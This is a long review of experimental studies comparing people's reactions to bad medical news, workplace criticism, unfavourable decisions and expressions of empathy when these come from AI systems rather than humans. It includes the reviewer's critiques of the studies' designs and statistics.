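Doctors want patients to stay calm, but they also need them to take in what the disease is and what happens next. Patients are bad at this under any conditions. Mayer and colleagues cite a review that found patients forget 40 to 80% of medical information immediately after a consultation, and that nearly half of what they remember may be wrong.

Their own volunteers did no better on the six open questions, such as which symptoms mark the onset of the disease. They got between 39% and 43% right, with no reliable difference between the groups. On the seven multiple-choice questions, the chatbot group scored lower than the video group by an average of less than one question, but that difference is not trivial relative to how much people varied (an effect size of about 0.7).

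Mayer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the chatbot group remembered less. The more convincing one is that people remember things better when they receive them in both words and images, and this group got almost everything as text. The other is that emotional strain may have left the group less able to retain what they read, but this is hard to reconcile with their reporting the least stress of the four groups.

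Lower stress was not consistently linked to better recall. People whose cortisol rose more, or fell less, tended to answer fewer open questions correctly in the in-person group but more in the avatar group. These relationships were small and the team tested many, so they may not replicate, but they give no reason to expect that calming a patient will by itself improve her recall. In earlier experiments that Mayer and colleagues cite, supportive remarks from a doctor reduced anxiety and improved recall, but the reduced stress did not fully explain the improvement.

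Whether the chatbot's calmer patients would be better off depends on what they had missed and whether they could look it up. Forgetting to book the next appointment could do much more harm than forgetting how a gene causes the disease. The volunteers had to answer from memory, but a real patient could reread the chat the next day, which most people can't do after talking to a doctor. Rereading it might remove the chatbot's disadvantage.

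The avatar group was calmer than the human groups and remembered as much as they did, but the news felt least real to this group, and volunteers rated the avatar conversation as less realistic than the other three. The chatbot group took the news as seriously as any other group but remembered less of it. A hospital would want a patient to be calmer, take the news seriously and remember it, and neither version of the AI clearly achieved all three.

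### From volunteers to patients

The volunteers were 26 years old on average, nearly four in five were women, and all were in good health. Although they knew the diagnosis was false, many felt at some moment that they might have the disease, but the average answer was below the middle of the scale in every group.

Pretending to be a patient in front of another person is also awkward, and this awkwardness may make it stressful to discuss a fake diagnosis with a human doctor. Mayer and colleagues raise this possibility, although they point out that they did not ask anyone to act. A chatbot would remove the awkwardness, and real patients wouldn't feel it. This explanation fits the stress ratings about as well as the others do. If it is right, the machine's advantage would shrink or disappear in a clinic.

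For a real patient who has just learned that she is dying, worry about what the doctor thinks of her is probably a small part of her distress. The doctor may be someone she has known for years, can decide on treatment, and is there for her to ask what to do now. The physicians in the experiment were strangers who followed a script and had no help to offer afterwards. Some patients, however, dread medical appointments so much that they avoid them, and even a modest reduction in stress could matter a great deal to them.

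The experiment also ended within hours with a full debriefing, but patients live with their news for much longer. The patients Alemdar and colleagues interviewed typically consulted a chatbot after receiving a result and before a clinician had explained it, so the chatbot's answer was one step in a process that could last for days. Stress in the first few minutes does little to predict whether a person will sleep that night.

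Mayer and colleagues collected their data between May and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so most of the volunteers had probably had little experience of a machine that converses well. The researchers think people today probably feel more positive about dealing with an AI. This change could make a machine's diagnosis less strange and the conversation even easier. It could equally make people take the diagnosis more seriously, and the volunteers who took it more seriously reported more stress with every kind of physician.

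## Shame, anger and self-doubt after a machine's criticism

An employee who gets a poor performance rating usually has to see it as her own doing, unlike someone who carries the gene for Huntington's disease and is not to blame for it. Experiments on workplace criticism therefore show how people react when a machine judges them personally. Several also measure specific reactions rather than overall stress, and they suggest that a machine's criticism is easier to bear than a person's in one way and harder in another.

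### Reactions that a single score hides

Suppose an employee learns that her work ranks in the bottom 30% of her department. She may feel shame because someone whose opinion matters has seen her fall short. She may feel angry because she thinks the rating is wrong or ignores her circumstances. She may also lose self-efficacy, the belief that she can do what the job requires. These reactions come from different beliefs, but she can have all three at once.

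Criticism from a machine could cause less shame than criticism from a manager but more anger. The average of the two reactions might then be the same for both sources, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the source makes no difference. A stress rating, like the one Mayer and colleagues used for medical news, could miss a loss of self-efficacy, because a person can calmly decide that she is no good at her job.

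Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting a written review from their manager. Everyone read the same text, which praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention in joint discussions. People expected to feel worse if the manager had sent an AI's text unchanged than if the manager had written it personally. They rated this feeling on a single scale from "very bad" to "very good", which can't distinguish self-doubt from resentment of the manager for not writing the review. Resentment seems more likely, because when the manager had written the text and used AI only to polish it, people reacted much as they did to a fully human review.

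### Less shame but more self-doubt

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback*, measured shame and self-efficacy separately in three experiments with 772 full-time employees in China and the United States. In the first two, participants imagined working for a media company and receiving a monthly performance report that criticised them for late, error-filled work and put them in the bottom 30% of the department. Everyone read the same criticism, but some read that their immediate supervisor had evaluated them and others that an AI system had.

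In the third experiment, participants suggested ideas for a company café where staff could also work. Whatever they wrote, either "Manager Wang" or an AI system then told them that they ranked in the bottom 30% and should "foster a rich imagination".

In all three experiments, participants rated from 1 to 5 how ashamed, humiliated and disgraced they felt, and how confident they were in their abilities. The table gives the averages, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

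| Experiment | Shame after leader | Shame after AI | Effect size | Self-efficacy after leader | Self-efficacy after AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, imagined (293 people) | 3.59 | 3.34 | 0.23 | 2.61 | 2.37 | 0.24 |
| United States, imagined (207) | 3.47 | 3.05 | 0.44 | 3.45 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| China, real task (272) | 3.04 | 2.67 | 0.39 | 2.83 | 2.46 | 0.37 |

People felt more shame after criticism from a leader and less confidence after criticism from an AI. All six differences were statistically significant, though the two in the first experiment were only barely so. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern appeared in two countries and with a real task. The size of the effect is less certain, because almost the same scenario produced a small gap in self-efficacy in China and a large one in the United States. The experiments don't show why.

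They also don't show that the AI's criticism lowered anyone's confidence, because participants didn't rate their self-efficacy beforehand and every group was criticised. The AI's criticism may have undermined people's confidence, or the leader's may have supported it. An employee might assume that a boss who takes the trouble to criticise her thinks she can do better.

### Whether people withdraw from work

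Li and colleagues also asked about withdrawal, which ranges from daydreaming at work to absence and resignation. They measured only intentions, with statements such as "I will have thoughts of being absent". People who felt more ashamed or less confident expected to withdraw more. An AI's criticism therefore weakens one of these motives for withdrawing and strengthens the other.

These two effects nearly cancel out. In the American experiment, lower shame after an AI's criticism accounted for 0.10 points less intended withdrawal on a five-point scale, while lower self-efficacy accounted for 0.12 points more. In the experiment with the real task, the figures were 0.09 points less and 0.08 points more.

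Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of a "dark side" of AI feedback, but a third figure in their American data conflicts with this. Among people with equal shame and equal self-efficacy, those whom the AI had criticised expected to withdraw 0.34 points less than those whom the leader had criticised. Together, the three figures imply that the AI's criticism led to about 0.3 points less intended withdrawal than the leader's. Something the researchers did not measure must have made the leader's criticism more off-putting. They suggest that fear could be involved, since a leader has more authority.

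The evidence for a link between these feelings and withdrawal is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of the source, because the researchers randomly assigned the source of the criticism but not the shame or self-doubt. An employee who already dislikes her job might report more shame and self-doubt and also think more about staying at home.

### People who think they understand AI

The American participants also rated how much they knew about AI. Among those who rated their knowledge low, the leader's criticism caused 0.67 points more shame than the AI's, while the gap in self-efficacy (0.37) could have been chance. Among those who rated it high, self-efficacy was 1.22 points lower after the AI's criticism than after the leader's, but the source made no clear difference to shame (0.13). Li and colleagues argue that people who think they understand AI see it as accurate and unbiased,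 and so take its criticism more seriously.

People who feel knowledgeable about AI may also differ from others in age, occupation or other ways, so in the third experiment the researchers tried to create the feeling themselves. Before the café task, participants took a test on AI whose questions had no factual answers. The researchers then told them they had done better than either 10% or 90% of test-takers, a figure assigned at random.

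| What participants learned about their AI knowledge | Shame after leader | Shame after AI | Self-efficacy after leader | Self-efficacy after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 10% | 3.15 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| Better than 90% | 2.93 | 2.82 | 3.07 | 2.40 |

The gaps between leader and AI match the American results, but the last two columns suggest a different explanation. After the AI's criticism, people who thought they knew a lot about AI were hardly less confident than people who thought they knew little (2.40 and 2.52). Their gap was larger mainly because they were more confident after the leader's criticism (3.07 and 2.61). Being told that you beat 90% of other people on a test could raise anyone's confidence, and this boost seems to have lasted after the leader's criticism but not after the AI's.

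That would still fit the explanation Li and colleagues give, because people who trusted the AI's judgement might have let it cancel out their flattering test score. But the score changed both how much people thought they knew about AI and how clever they felt. A flattering score on a test about something else, such as geography, would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Anger at the machine

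In *Shame or Anger?*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared shame with anger, which Li and colleagues did not ask about, in an experiment with 265 employees in China. Participants read about a company that classified ten of its 200 engineers as "below standard" one month, in line with a policy of flagging about 5%. One of the ten was Chen Yu, a software engineer. In one version, a man called Li Ming and his appraisal team made the decision, and in the other, an AI system called AX-300 did. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Chen Yu would feel various emotions.

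Participants felt much more shame after criticism from a human than from an AI (averages of 3.57 and 2.88), but slightly less anger (2.05 and 2.25). The article gives effect sizes of 0.777 for shame and 0.762 for anger. These can't be right, because the gap in shame was more than three times the gap in anger and the ratings were about equally spread out. The printed figures appear to be the pooled standard deviations. Dividing the gaps by them gives effect sizes of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger, with a 95% interval for anger of roughly 0.03 to 0.52.

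Participants expected little anger in either case, since both averages were near the bottom of the scale. One of the three anger questions was whether Chen Yu would feel "upset", which could also mean sad.

The large difference in shame also needs some caution. Liao and colleagues asked about Chen Yu so that participants wouldn't try to make a good impression when describing their own feelings, but the ratings therefore show how people think a stranger would react. The two texts also differed in more than the assessor's name. The leader's version stressed personal evaluation, with Li Ming and his team solely accountable for the result, while the AI's version described a rigorous system that worked from data. This emphasis could have made the leader's verdict seem more shameful, and may partly explain why the effect was at least twice as large as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

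Liao and colleagues expected more anger at the AI because an automated system can seem rigid, gives no reasons and doesn't listen to objections. But the company in the story published no scores, criteria or explanations in either version. If a lack of reasons caused the extra anger, participants must have assumed some other difference between the versions, for example that Li Ming would at least hear Chen Yu out if he complained. Another possibility is that an employee who resents an AI's rating is really angry with the managers who installed the system, since Zhou and colleagues found that people generally hold machines less responsible than humans.

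In a second study, Liao and colleagues surveyed 659 employees at nine Chinese companies. Employees who reported more criticism from their leader also reported more shame (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Those who reported more criticism from an AI also reported more anger (0.33). The link between a leader's criticism and shame was weaker among employees who trusted their leader.

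Shame was correlated with efforts to learn new skills and take on interesting projects, and anger with efforts to make the job less demanding. This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that ashamed people want to withdraw. Shame could plausibly do both, as when someone avoids her boss for a week but works late to win back his respect. But the survey is weak evidence on this point. Its correlations between emotions and behaviour were 0.86 and 0.88, so high that the questions may hardly have measured separate things, and all the answers were self-reported.

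### Whether a mindless source can still hurt

Everyone in the experiments by Li and Liao read some criticism, so a comparison with no criticism has to come from another study. In *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback*, Thuillard, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave 89 students in Switzerland word puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to find a word that links three others, such as "sick" for "home", "sea" and "stomach". Most of the puzzles were so hard that fewer than one in ten people could solve them, which made a bad result believable.

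One group learned that the experimenter's supervisor would assess their answers, and another that deep-learning software would. After five minutes, the experimenter brought in a folder with the assessment, handwritten for the first group and printed for the second. Both groups received the same deliberately harsh text, with remarks such as "Extremely low score". Because a human handed over the folder each time, the experiment did not test the effect of receiving criticism directly from a machine. A third group simply had a five-minute break.

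Both groups that received criticism were angrier and in a worse mood than the group that had a break. They also reported more stress, although for the software group this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Stress, anger and mood did not differ reliably between people criticized by the supervisor and those criticized by the software. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in anger as small as the one Liao and colleagues found.

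The students' self-esteem was not reliably lower after criticism from either source. The supervisor's criticism distracted them from their later tasks more than the software's did, according to a scale that included the statement "The feedback I received made me question my abilities". This is only weak evidence against the finding that an AI's criticism causes more self-doubt, because that statement was one of six and the article reports only the combined score. Thuillard and colleagues suggest that people may protect their self-esteem by deciding that criticism is unfair, and the students considered the software less fair than the supervisor.

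A machine can cause distress without criticising anyone. In the online game Cyberball, a participant throws a ball back and forth with other players, who after a while stop throwing it to her. People left out in this way report lower self-esteem and less sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence. *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004) found that being left out had a comparable negative effect even when participants believed they were playing against a computer.

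This result is hard to explain if rejection hurts only because another mind has chosen to reject us. It fits Reeves and Nass's view that people react to social cues automatically. But being left out of a game is also dull, and someone who never gets the ball has less control, whoever the other players are. Some of the effect may therefore come from something other than feeling rejected, although boredom is a poor explanation for a lost sense of belonging. The player's abilities aren't judged in the game either, so the result doesn't show how much a low rating from a machine would hurt.

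In *Person- versus computer-mediated feedback*, Kluger and Adler (1993) compared feedback on a task from a person with feedback from a computer. Participants received feedback automatically, only if they asked, or not at all. Feedback from either source reduced motivation compared with no feedback. But feedback from a person also made people perform worse than when a person was present and gave none. How much it harmed performance depended on people's self-esteem and self-consciousness.

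These results fit the idea that a human critic has an effect beyond that of the bad news itself. Motivation fell whatever the source, but self-consciousness mattered when a person gave the feedback. Thuillard and colleagues point out, however, that this experiment changed both who assessed the participants and who delivered the feedback, so people may have been reacting to a human judge or merely to someone's presence. The students in their own experiment performed no worse after criticism from either source, perhaps because the supervisor never entered the room. In a companion experiment where an experimenter gave the criticism in person, many participants made excuses, such as having slept badly.

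Kluger and Adler also found that people were more likely to ask a computer for feedback than to ask a person. *The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood*, a laboratory study of feedback seeking, found that people asked for feedback more often both when a computer produced it and when a computer only passed it on. The second result suggests that part of the relief comes from not having to face the critic. Receiving a manager's criticism by email might therefore spare an employee some embarrassment, even though the manager still thinks poorly of her work.

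### A verdict without an insult

Thuillard and colleagues cite research in which people blamed and distrusted harsh human critics and thought the critics meant harm. People who assume an AI is objective don't have these reasons to ignore its criticism, so they may find it less insulting but harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why an AI's criticism caused less shame but left people less confident.

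*A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this argument. Its four experiments compared reactions to criticism from an AI and from a human manager. On objective tasks, where performance can be counted, people were more motivated to improve after the AI's criticism. On subjective tasks, where performance is a matter of opinion, they were more motivated after the manager's. The source affected how far people looked for the cause in themselves, and this explained its effect on their motivation.

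An AI's verdict may therefore be hard to dismiss only when people think that data can settle the question. A sales representative can't easily dispute software's count of her sales, but if the same software rates her as bad at dealing with colleagues, she can object that software can't understand people. The café task is evidence against this limit, because participants were less confident after the AI's criticism than after the manager's, even though judging ideas for a café is largely a matter of opinion. A precise-sounding rank in the bottom 30% may have made an opinion look like a measurement. Li and colleagues did not ask how objective participants thought either source was, so their data can't confirm this.

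People who blame themselves can also react differently. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues they wanted to improve, while in those by Li and colleagues they doubted that they could do the job. The difference may lie in what they thought was wrong. Someone who blames a lack of effort can try harder next month, but a person told she needs more imagination may see little she can do. None of these experiments varied whether the criticism was about effort or ability.

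The lack of insult in a machine's criticism may matter most to people who are especially sensitive to shame. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Saving face* that criticism from an AI made employees who feared losing face more motivated to learn and less inclined to brood over the relationship. *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption* reports that people were more willing to act on criticism from an AI than from a leader, but more willing to act on praise from a leader. The social importance of a leader's opinion seems to make praise more welcome and criticism harder to use.

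If a machine's criticism is hard to dismiss because people see the machine as objective, then learning that it is often wrong should restore some of their self-confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose faith in a forecasting model after watching it make errors, but nobody in these experiments on criticism learned how accurate the AI was. Employees may never learn how accurate their employer's AI is, so a capable employee could keep doubting herself because of a wrong rating.

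## Accepting an unfavourable decision made by a machine

Suppose an employee has worked for months towards a promotion, and a colleague gets it instead. She may believe the verdict that the colleague's record is stronger than hers. She may think the decision fair, meaning that whoever made it used sensible criteria and applied them evenly. She may also comply, meaning that she doesn't appeal. None of these guarantees the others. She could think the decision unfair but not appeal because doing so would sour relations with her manager, or think it fair and appeal anyway in case somebody made a mistake.

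Chao and Choi, two management researchers, use a similar example in an article for managers. They expect the employee to be just as disappointed if an AI system made the decision, but more willing to see it as fair and much less likely to challenge it. Their experiments support the claim about fairness, but did not test whether people would challenge the decision.

### Bad outcomes seem fairer from an AI

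*For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. Nearly all the experiments were about imagined disputes or accidents at work. In the first, students imagined being an intern who disagreed with another intern about who deserved a job offer and the credit for a project. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled the dispute, for or against them. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. Two later experiments used a similar dispute about a bonus.

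The table shows how many points higher the AI scored than the manager. The 0.29 does not appear in the article but can be calculated from its published coefficients.

| Participants | At stake | Gap after a bad outcome | Gap after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 students in Asia | Job offer | 0.72 | −0.23 |
| 421 adults in the US | Bonus | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| 1,092 adults, mostly in Europe and Africa | Bonus | 0.29 | Not tested |

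The published standard errors suggest effect sizes of roughly 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three gaps after a bad outcome. The smallest comes from the largest experiment, the only one of the three that the researchers registered in advance. After a good outcome, fairness ratings for the AI and the manager did not reliably differ, but this doesn't prove that people found them equally fair, because the interval for the American participants (−0.70 to 0.09) is compatible with a moderate preference for the human.

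The outcome mattered far more than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Losing the dispute lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points among the students and by 2.35 among the Americans. The employee who misses her promotion will probably think less of whoever decided against her. Having an AI decide would soften that reaction but not prevent it.

Two further experiments varied how bad the outcome was. Participants imagined causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and then receiving no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. They found the AI's decision more acceptable because they saw the AI as fairer, but only when the penalty was dismissal.

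These experiments measured acceptance by asking people how acceptable the decision was. The effects they found were indirect. The AI seemed fairer, and people who saw more fairness found the decision more acceptable. This doesn't establish that people accepted the AI's decisions more overall, because something else about the AI could have reduced acceptance.

In one experiment, 218 students did a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. After a practice round, either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their performance, and all of the students were told to do five more rounds. They rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who thought the decision was fairer did better in the final round. Choi and Chao treat performance in that round as a sign of engagement. But the students had no chance to challenge the decision, and people sometimes work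 harder to prove a judge wrong.

This experiment also looked at why the AI seemed fairer. The students considered it more objective and less emotional than the assistant, but only the lack of emotion was linked, through greater perceived fairness, to better scores in the final round.

### A reminder that algorithms copy people

In the largest experiment, all participants imagined losing the bonus. One group read that the company's AI had made the decision and that an AI trained on managers' past decisions can learn to repeat their biases. Chao and Choi say this reminder removed the AI's advantage over the manager.

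The numbers don't quite show that. The article describes its results as comparisons between pairs of groups, but the analysis compared each group with the average of all three. This explains why the article gives the same difference, 0.01, when it compares the AI with the reminder to the manager and to the ordinary AI. Those two figures can't both be right, because the manager and the ordinary AI differed from each other.

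According to the same coefficients, the ordinary AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager, and the AI with the reminder scored about 0.16 above. The reminder seems to have removed a little less than half the gap. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the reminder could have removed the whole gap or none of it. Choi and Chao acknowledge that the two AI groups did not differ reliably and that some of the AI's advantage may persist.

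### Greed, generosity and self-esteem

A machine's decisions may also seem less offensive because people don't suspect it of selfish motives. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) studied customers who received an offer that was worse or better than expected. When the offer was worse, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better, they responded more positively if it came from a human.

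One example is a passenger whose ride home unexpectedly costs three times as much as the ride out. If a person set the price, the passenger may think that person greedy. People don't usually think of software as greedy or generous, so when software sets the price, they are less annoyed by an increase and less grateful for a discount.

Making a machine look human partly reverses this. Garvey and colleagues found that people saw stronger intentions behind an offer from a more humanlike AI, and responded better when the offer was good. When the news is bad, a human appearance can make customers suspicious, according to the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for leveraging AI in the customer experience*. A company that wants people to accept rejections quietly would therefore do better with a machine that doesn't look human. Garvey and colleagues ask whether it is ethical to use AI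 to overcome people's resistance to poor offers. But they also recommend AI for delivering rejections and negative evaluations, which are rather different from the offers they studied.

Unlike a high price, a rejection often reflects on the customer. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) studied these more personal decisions, such as the outcome of an application. Contrary to managers' predictions, people in ten studies reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but their reaction to a rejection depended less on whether an algorithm or a human had made it.

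In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the results by people's wish to think well of themselves. Applicants like to credit an acceptance to their own merits, which is easier when a person has chosen them. They blame a rejection on the decision-maker, whether human or machine. In one study, all participants applied to a country club and were accepted. They liked the club less when a robot had reviewed their application than when a person called Sam had. When the reviewer was an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam, they liked the club about as much as when it was the real person.

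These results seem to conflict with those of Choi and Chao, who found a difference for bad outcomes and none for good ones. Choi and Chao suggest that people pay most attention to the source when they gain something new or lose something they already have. Yalcin's applicants could gain a new relationship with an organisation, while Choi and Chao's participants already belonged to one and could lose their standing in it. But this distinction is hard to apply, because a bonus is also a gain, and the employee who wants a promotion already belongs to the company but doesn't yet have the new job.

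The studies also differ in that Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, while the country club study asked how people felt about the club. The employee could therefore consider the software fairer than her manager and still be just as unhappy with her employer. Likewise, a successful candidate could think both sources fair but enjoy the news more from a person. Choi and Chao's earlier conference abstract, *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (2021), supports this second possibility. It reports that people responded less positively to an AI's favourable decisions because the AI seemed less sociable.

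### Refusing an unfair offer

Economists can use the ultimatum game to measure compliance without asking people how they feel. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse low offers.

The review *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that people refuse unfair offers more often when they come from a human than from a computer. They may want to punish the human or teach them to offer more next time, which makes little sense with a computer that makes the same offer whatever happens.

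*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment with 626 people. The researchers offered each participant 10 cents out of a dollar and said the offer came from either another participant or a recently developed AI. Among those who thought it came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person. Participants also thought the AI relied more on reason, and the researchers argue that this belief led participants to respond more rationally. But just over half turned down the AI's offer, perhaps because they disliked the unequal split whoever had proposed it.

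Other recent experiments suggest the opposite. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites a study by Dvorak and colleagues in which people demanded more before accepting an offer from an LLM than from a human. It also cites a study by Borthakur and colleagues in which participants refused unfavourable offers more often from an AI than from a human, and reported more negative emotions afterwards. Borthakur's participants played repeatedly, so some may have refused in order to teach the AI to offer more, which would be pointless in a single round.

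People's reactions may also depend on whom they imagine behind the machine. In two experiments with 2,658 people in the UK and the US, Niszczota and Antoniou paid participants for correctly guessing how most others would judge various choices in games. Some of these choices were made by a human and others by an LLM to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer from the LLM than from a human. One explanation is that a low offer from a machine looks like an attempt by its user to exploit someone while avoiding the blame. However, participants thought it just as appropriate for the LLM as for a human to refuse someone's offer.

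*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) complicates this explanation. People bargained in several stages with another participant or with a GPT-based AI, and were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. They were more willing to accept them from the AI when its earnings could benefit another participant. Refusing would then have hurt someone who had not made the unfair offer. People have less sympathy for someone who uses a machine to make low offers.

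Zhou and colleagues found no clear average difference in how people played economic games against machines and against humans (−0.09, interval −0.18 to 0.01). When the two sides had opposing goals, people were more satisfied with machines than with humans (0.49, from six studies). This fits the idea that losing to a machine bothers people less, but people can be satisfied with an encounter without thinking its outcome fair.

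Refusing an offer in these games is also only roughly like appealing against a missed promotion. The player gives up money to punish the other side and can't get a better offer in that round, while the employee appeals in the hope of changing the result. An offer of 10 cents also doesn't imply that the player deserves no more.

### Why the absence of a motive does not make a decision fair

The experiments by Garvey and by Choi suggest that people may reason about the missed promotion roughly as follows:

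1. The software has no feelings about the employee and nothing to gain from rejecting her.
2. A decision-maker with no feelings or interests is not biased.
3. An unbiased decision is fair.
4. The employee therefore has no good reason to challenge a decision made by the software.

This reasoning is partly right, because spite and favouritism do cause unfair decisions, and software has neither. If her manager dislikes her or wants to promote a friend, software that uses relevant criteria may well treat her better.

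However, the company that uses the software does have interests. It might want to promote as few people as possible to save money, and it chooses what the software counts and the threshold for promotion. An employee who looks for a motive only in the software will miss the people who made those choices. A passenger who pays triple for a ride is in a similar position, since the company that uses the pricing software wants to make money.

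Software can also be biased without having feelings or interests. Suppose the company trained its software on 20 years of promotions, during which managers tended to pass over women who had taken maternity leave. The software could learn that a gap in someone's record predicts rejection, and mark down women who have taken leave. Choi and Chao cite a 2018 press report of a similar case, in which Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that was biased against women.

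Even an unbiased decision can be unfair. A coin toss favours nobody, but it would be an unfair way to choose between two candidates if one had clearly earned the job. Software that ranks people by how many emails they send could treat everyone alike and still be unfair, because that is a poor measure of merit. Choi and Chao's fairness scale can't easily detect this problem, because two of its three questions ask about bias and impartiality.

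A fair procedure can still produce a mistake. The software might have mixed up the employee's sales figures with someone else's, and an appeal is how she would find out. Chao and Choi worry less that employees will rebel against AI than that they will resign themselves to its decisions, and they recommend clear explanations, a way to appeal and regular checks for bias. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a company's software is fair, because employees may have resigned themselves to its decisions.

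### Feeling reduced to a number

People sometimes consider humans fairer than machines when the news is bad. In the experiment by Thuillard and colleagues, students who received harsh criticism considered software less fair than a supervisor. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Fan and Qi, 2026), 250 pupils in China, aged about 13, imagined getting a mark for mathematics homework from either their teacher or an AI system. They considered the teacher's mark fairer and more acceptable.

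Some of the pupils also read an explanation, which said that they had lost four points out of ten for skipping steps. The explanation widened the gap in the teacher's favour, even though people often complain that they can't see how AI reaches its decisions. Pupils may value an explanation more from someone who knows their work. However, Zhang and colleagues assigned one whole class to each version, so differences between the classes could have produced these results.

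Choi and Chao recognise that software that ignores personal circumstances may seem either objective or rigid and impersonal. They cite Newman, Fast and Harmon's *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, which argues that people can resent an algorithm's decisions about staff because it reduces them to what it can count. Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that his team's unfinished research has similarly found that employees feel "alienated and objectified" when an algorithm judges how good they are.

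The scenarios in *For Me or Against Me* may have prevented this objection. In the dispute and accident scenarios of the first four experiments, participants read that the AI would consider each person's previous behaviour at work as well as company policy. Real employees are rarely told this, and may suspect that the software has only a few numbers about them.

Participants also had no chance to give their side to either decision-maker. Many people want a hearing before a decision that affects them, even if it doesn't change the result. The employee might accept a rejection from a manager who listened to her for half an hour more readily than one from software that never asked her anything. Choi and Chao did not test this, but they suggest that a lack of emotion may be less of an advantage when the decision-maker has to talk to people. They also did not test how the decision was communicated.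 An employee might prefer software to assess her but a person to tell her the result, or she might prefer a person to assess her and software to tell her, so that she can be alone when she finds out.

### A diagnosis is not a decision against someone

The main advantage a machine seems to have when making a bad offer is its lack of selfish motives, but this matters little when the news is a diagnosis. Unlike the refusal of a promotion, cancer isn't a decision that someone could have made differently. A pathologist who finds a tumour gains nothing from it and can't be accused of favouring another patient. A patient may feel that the illness is unfair, but this has nothing to do with who or what made the diagnosis.

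Choi and Chao based their prediction partly on research by Ditto and colleagues, who found that people think harder about whether a diagnosis is valid when it is unfavourable. But a patient who questions an unfavourable diagnosis mostly wants to know whether the test is accurate. An impartial machine can still misread a scan, so evidence of how often it is right should reassure her more than its impartiality.

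Motives matter again when a medical assessment decides what someone will get. An insurer saves money by refusing to pay for a treatment, and a government saves money by finding a disabled person fit for work. A patient may also suspect that a doctor dismissed her pain because she is a woman. These people might consider a machine fairer for the same reasons as the employee, and they could be wrong for the same reasons. The insurer still saves money when its software refuses the claim, and software trained on the notes of dismissive doctors may learn to dismiss the same kinds of patients.

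Compliance also has different consequences in medicine. If the employee doesn't appeal, the company avoids some trouble and she may lose a job she deserved. A patient who accepts a correct diagnosis can start treatment, so accepting it mainly benefits her. But if the diagnosis is wrong, accepting it without a second opinion could lead to needless surgery. So it would be more useful to know whether people question a machine's wrong results than whether they accept its results in general. Choi and Chao's experiments can't show this, because participants had no way to tell whether the decision against them was right.

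## Whether comfort from a machine helps

A patient who believes and accepts her diagnosis may still need consoling. If she tells a chatbot that she is frightened, it may reply with empathic wording, such as "That sounds terrifying." The reply may also make her feel understood, for instance if it correctly says that she is less afraid of dying than of leaving her children. Being cared about is different, because it requires someone who minds what happens to her.

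Psychologists divide empathy in a similar way. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, distinguish perspective taking (working out what another person thinks and feels), experience sharing (feeling some of it too) and concern (which includes wanting to reduce the person's suffering). A language model can write sympathetic sentences and describe someone's feelings accurately enough for her to feel understood. Most researchers assume it has no feelings or motives of its own, so people disagree about whether it can offer anything like care. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, argue that different medical uses require different sets of these abilities. A program that only has to word a result gently may need much less than one that keeps a dying patient company.

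### Ratings by readers who don't know the source

Readers who don't know who wrote a reply often find an AI's more empathic than a human's. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies in which chatbots and health professionals replied to real patients' messages, on subjects including cancer and blood test results. Thirteen studies favoured at least one chatbot, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. The team could pool 13 of the 15 studies, and in these ChatGPT's average advantage was 0.87 (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale.

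In one of these studies, health professionals rated 45.1% of a chatbot's answers as empathic, but only 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers answering strangers' questions on the website Reddit, so they may write differently when they reply to their own patients. Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias. Most of the studies used a single home-made question about empathy, and none had the patient who asked for help rate the reply.

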